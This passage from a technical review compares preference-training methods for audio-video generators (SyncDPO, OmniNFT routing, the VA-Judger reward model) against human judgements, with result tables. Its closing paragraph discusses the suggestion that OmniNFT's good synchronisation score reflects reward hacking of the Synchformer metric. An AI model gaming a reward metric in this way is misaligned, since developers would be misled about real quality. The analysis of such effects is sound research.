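SyncDPO had the best timing on all three benchmarks. On VABench, most of the gain came from imitating the real clips, but on AVSync15 imitation made the timing worse, so training against the mistimed clips clearly helped. Ordinary DPO improved timing little on VABench, even though its pairs were selected using DeSync. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that generated clips alone make weak preference pairs.

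On GreatestHits, SyncDPO improved timing but worsened FVD, which rose by 9%, whereas imitation lowered it. On AVSync15, SyncDPO improved FVD slightly. Ten annotators compared SyncDPO with imitation on 40 clips and preferred SyncDPO's timing, but Cheng and colleagues had picked prompts on which the original model was visibly out of sync. The annotators did not compare SyncDPO with ordinary DPO.

### Sending each score to its own stream

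A generator can also vary both streams at once if training keeps their scores separate. *OmniNFT* (2026) uses the advantage for video quality to train the video part of the model, the advantage for audio quality to train the audio part, and the advantage for synchronisation to train both. In the example with three clips, this would reinforce the best video despite its poor soundtrack, without a separate phase for each stream.

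With routing, the sound and picture of an out-of-sync clip get the same penalty, whichever is at fault. Some of the sounds and pictures in the group may also have had partners that were easier or harder to match. AV-GRPO reduces this ambiguity, but Xu and colleagues did not include *OmniNFT* in their comparison, so it is unclear how much the ambiguity matters.

*OmniNFT* also gives some regions of a clip more weight than others and adjusts gradients layer by layer, to correct an imbalance between the two streams. Zhu and colleagues used a similar scheme for DreamX-Creator in August 2026. With A_v, A_a and A_av for the advantages on video, audio and their match, the two parts train on

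video: A_v + A_av

audio: A_a + A_av

Within the video, mouths and objects that make sounds matter most for timing. Zhu and colleagues find them from the attention between the towers, which gives each region i a relevance score s_i. With μ and d for the mean and standard deviation of these scores within the frame, the region's weight is

1 + α · σ( (s_i − μ)/d )

At α = 1, for example, an average region has a weight of 1.5, and a region two standard deviations above average has a weight of 1.88. All regions still share the clip's advantage, so the weights direct training towards important regions without evaluating each one separately. LoGo does evaluate parts of a 3D scene separately.

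Training used only 1,000 pairs of a first frame and a prompt. Synchronisation error (DeSync) fell from 0.190 to 0.135, and semantic similarity between sound and picture rose slightly, from 0.261 to 0.268. Visual quality barely changed, but the word error rate in speech rose from 11.1% to 12.3%. A developer would need to track both synchronisation and word error rate, because better lip synchronisation is of limited use if the words are wrong.

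DreamX-Creator's final stage sharpens the picture to 2K resolution without changing the sound, and Zhu and colleagues designed it to preserve timing. Yet DeSync rose to 0.173 after this stage, which cancels about two thirds of the improvement from preference training. Either the sharpening shifts visible events slightly, or Synchformer's estimate depends partly on how the picture looks, in which case DeSync does not measure timing alone.

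### Whether people's preferences can be split

*VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) objects to rewards that score picture and sound separately. It argues that people's preferences for video with sound cannot be split into independent judgements of each. A sad scene with cheerful music may fail as a whole even if its pictures and sound are both excellent. On this view, training against separate scores encourages clips that do well on every score but seem incoherent to viewers.

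Their alternative is VA-Judger, a reward model that takes in the prompt and two complete clips. It was trained mainly on about 9,100 pairs in which people chose the better clip and marked their reasons. Both clips in each pair came from the same generator, so the differences were often subtle. The table shows how often several scorers matched people's choices on 1,150 other pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The easy pairs differ clearly in quality, the close pairs resemble the training data, and the last group comes from commercial generators not used in training, such as Veo 3.1 and Sora 2.

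| | Easy pairs | Close pairs | New generators | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchformer | 61.5% | 46.8% | 48.2% | 52.5% |
| JavisScore | 60.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| Seven automatic scores combined | 67.0% | 58.0% | 52.4% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni, before this training | 63.3% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 57.8% |
| VA-Judger | 76.3% | 66.0% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

The automatic scores predict human preferences poorly, which is a serious problem for every method in this section that trains on them. This result is weaker evidence that preferences cannot be split into separate qualities, because a score for audio quality may fail by measuring audio quality badly. The combination also weighted all seven scores equally, whereas VA-Judger learned from thousands of human choices. Fitting the weights to the same choices would have been a fairer test.

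The results for Qwen3-Omni, the model from which Huang and colleagues built VA-Judger, suggest that VA-Judger's advantage comes mainly from human labels. Qwen3-Omni also takes in sound and picture together and used the same list of criteria, yet it did no better than the combined separate scores. On the new generators, CLAP, which compares only the soundtrack with the prompt, agreed with people 66.2% of the time, slightly more often than VA-Judger. CLAP was the best of more than 25 scores on that group, so its lead may be luck, but a scorer that ignores the picture should not do about as well as VA-Judger if only a joint judgement works.

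VA-Judger itself splits its judgement of each clip into five ratings from 1 to 10, for fit with the prompt, agreement between sound and picture, audio quality, video quality, and completeness, then adds them up. When Huang and colleagues used it to train LTX-2, an earlier relative of LTX-2.3, they kept *OmniNFT*'s routing, sending the audio rating to the audio part of the model, the video rating to the video part, and the average of the other three to both. The strong form of their claim therefore conflicts with their own method. The method is consistent with a weaker form, that some of the scores must depend on both streams. The hypothetical generator of barks and meows also needed such a score, because separate scores for sound and picture led it to produce barking cats. AV-DPO, AV-GRPO and *OmniNFT* all include one.

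The routing stayed the same, so the experiment is a useful comparison of scorers. *OmniNFT* took its rewards from separate automatic scores, including DeSync. Twenty people chose the best of three clips for each of 200 prompts, and the last column shows how often they chose each model's clip.

| | Visual quality | Audio quality | CLIP | AV-IB | DeSync | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 2.248 | 4.767 | 0.303 | 0.091 | 0.430 | 10.1% |
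| *OmniNFT* | 3.727 | 5.399 | 0.298 | 0.154 | 0.226 | 27.6% |
| VA-Judger | 3.942 | 5.610 | 0.326 | 0.265 | 0.592 | 62.3% |

People strongly preferred the model trained with VA-Judger. They also preferred clips from the model trained on *OmniNFT*'s separate scores to the original model's, although the picture matched the prompt slightly less well after that training. Human preferences and automatic scores differed most on timing, as the model people liked best had the worst DeSync, worse even than before training.

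Huang and colleagues suggest that *OmniNFT*'s low DeSync reflects reward hacking, which fits the finding that Synchformer agreed with people only slightly more often than chance. But a poor DeSync could also be a real fault that viewers forgave because the clips were better in other ways. VA-Judger treats timing as one part of a broad rating for agreement between sound and picture, then averages that rating with two others, so a generator can gain more from content that fits the prompt than from sounds that start on time. Asking participants about timing separately, and not only for an overall preference, would have distinguished the two explanations.
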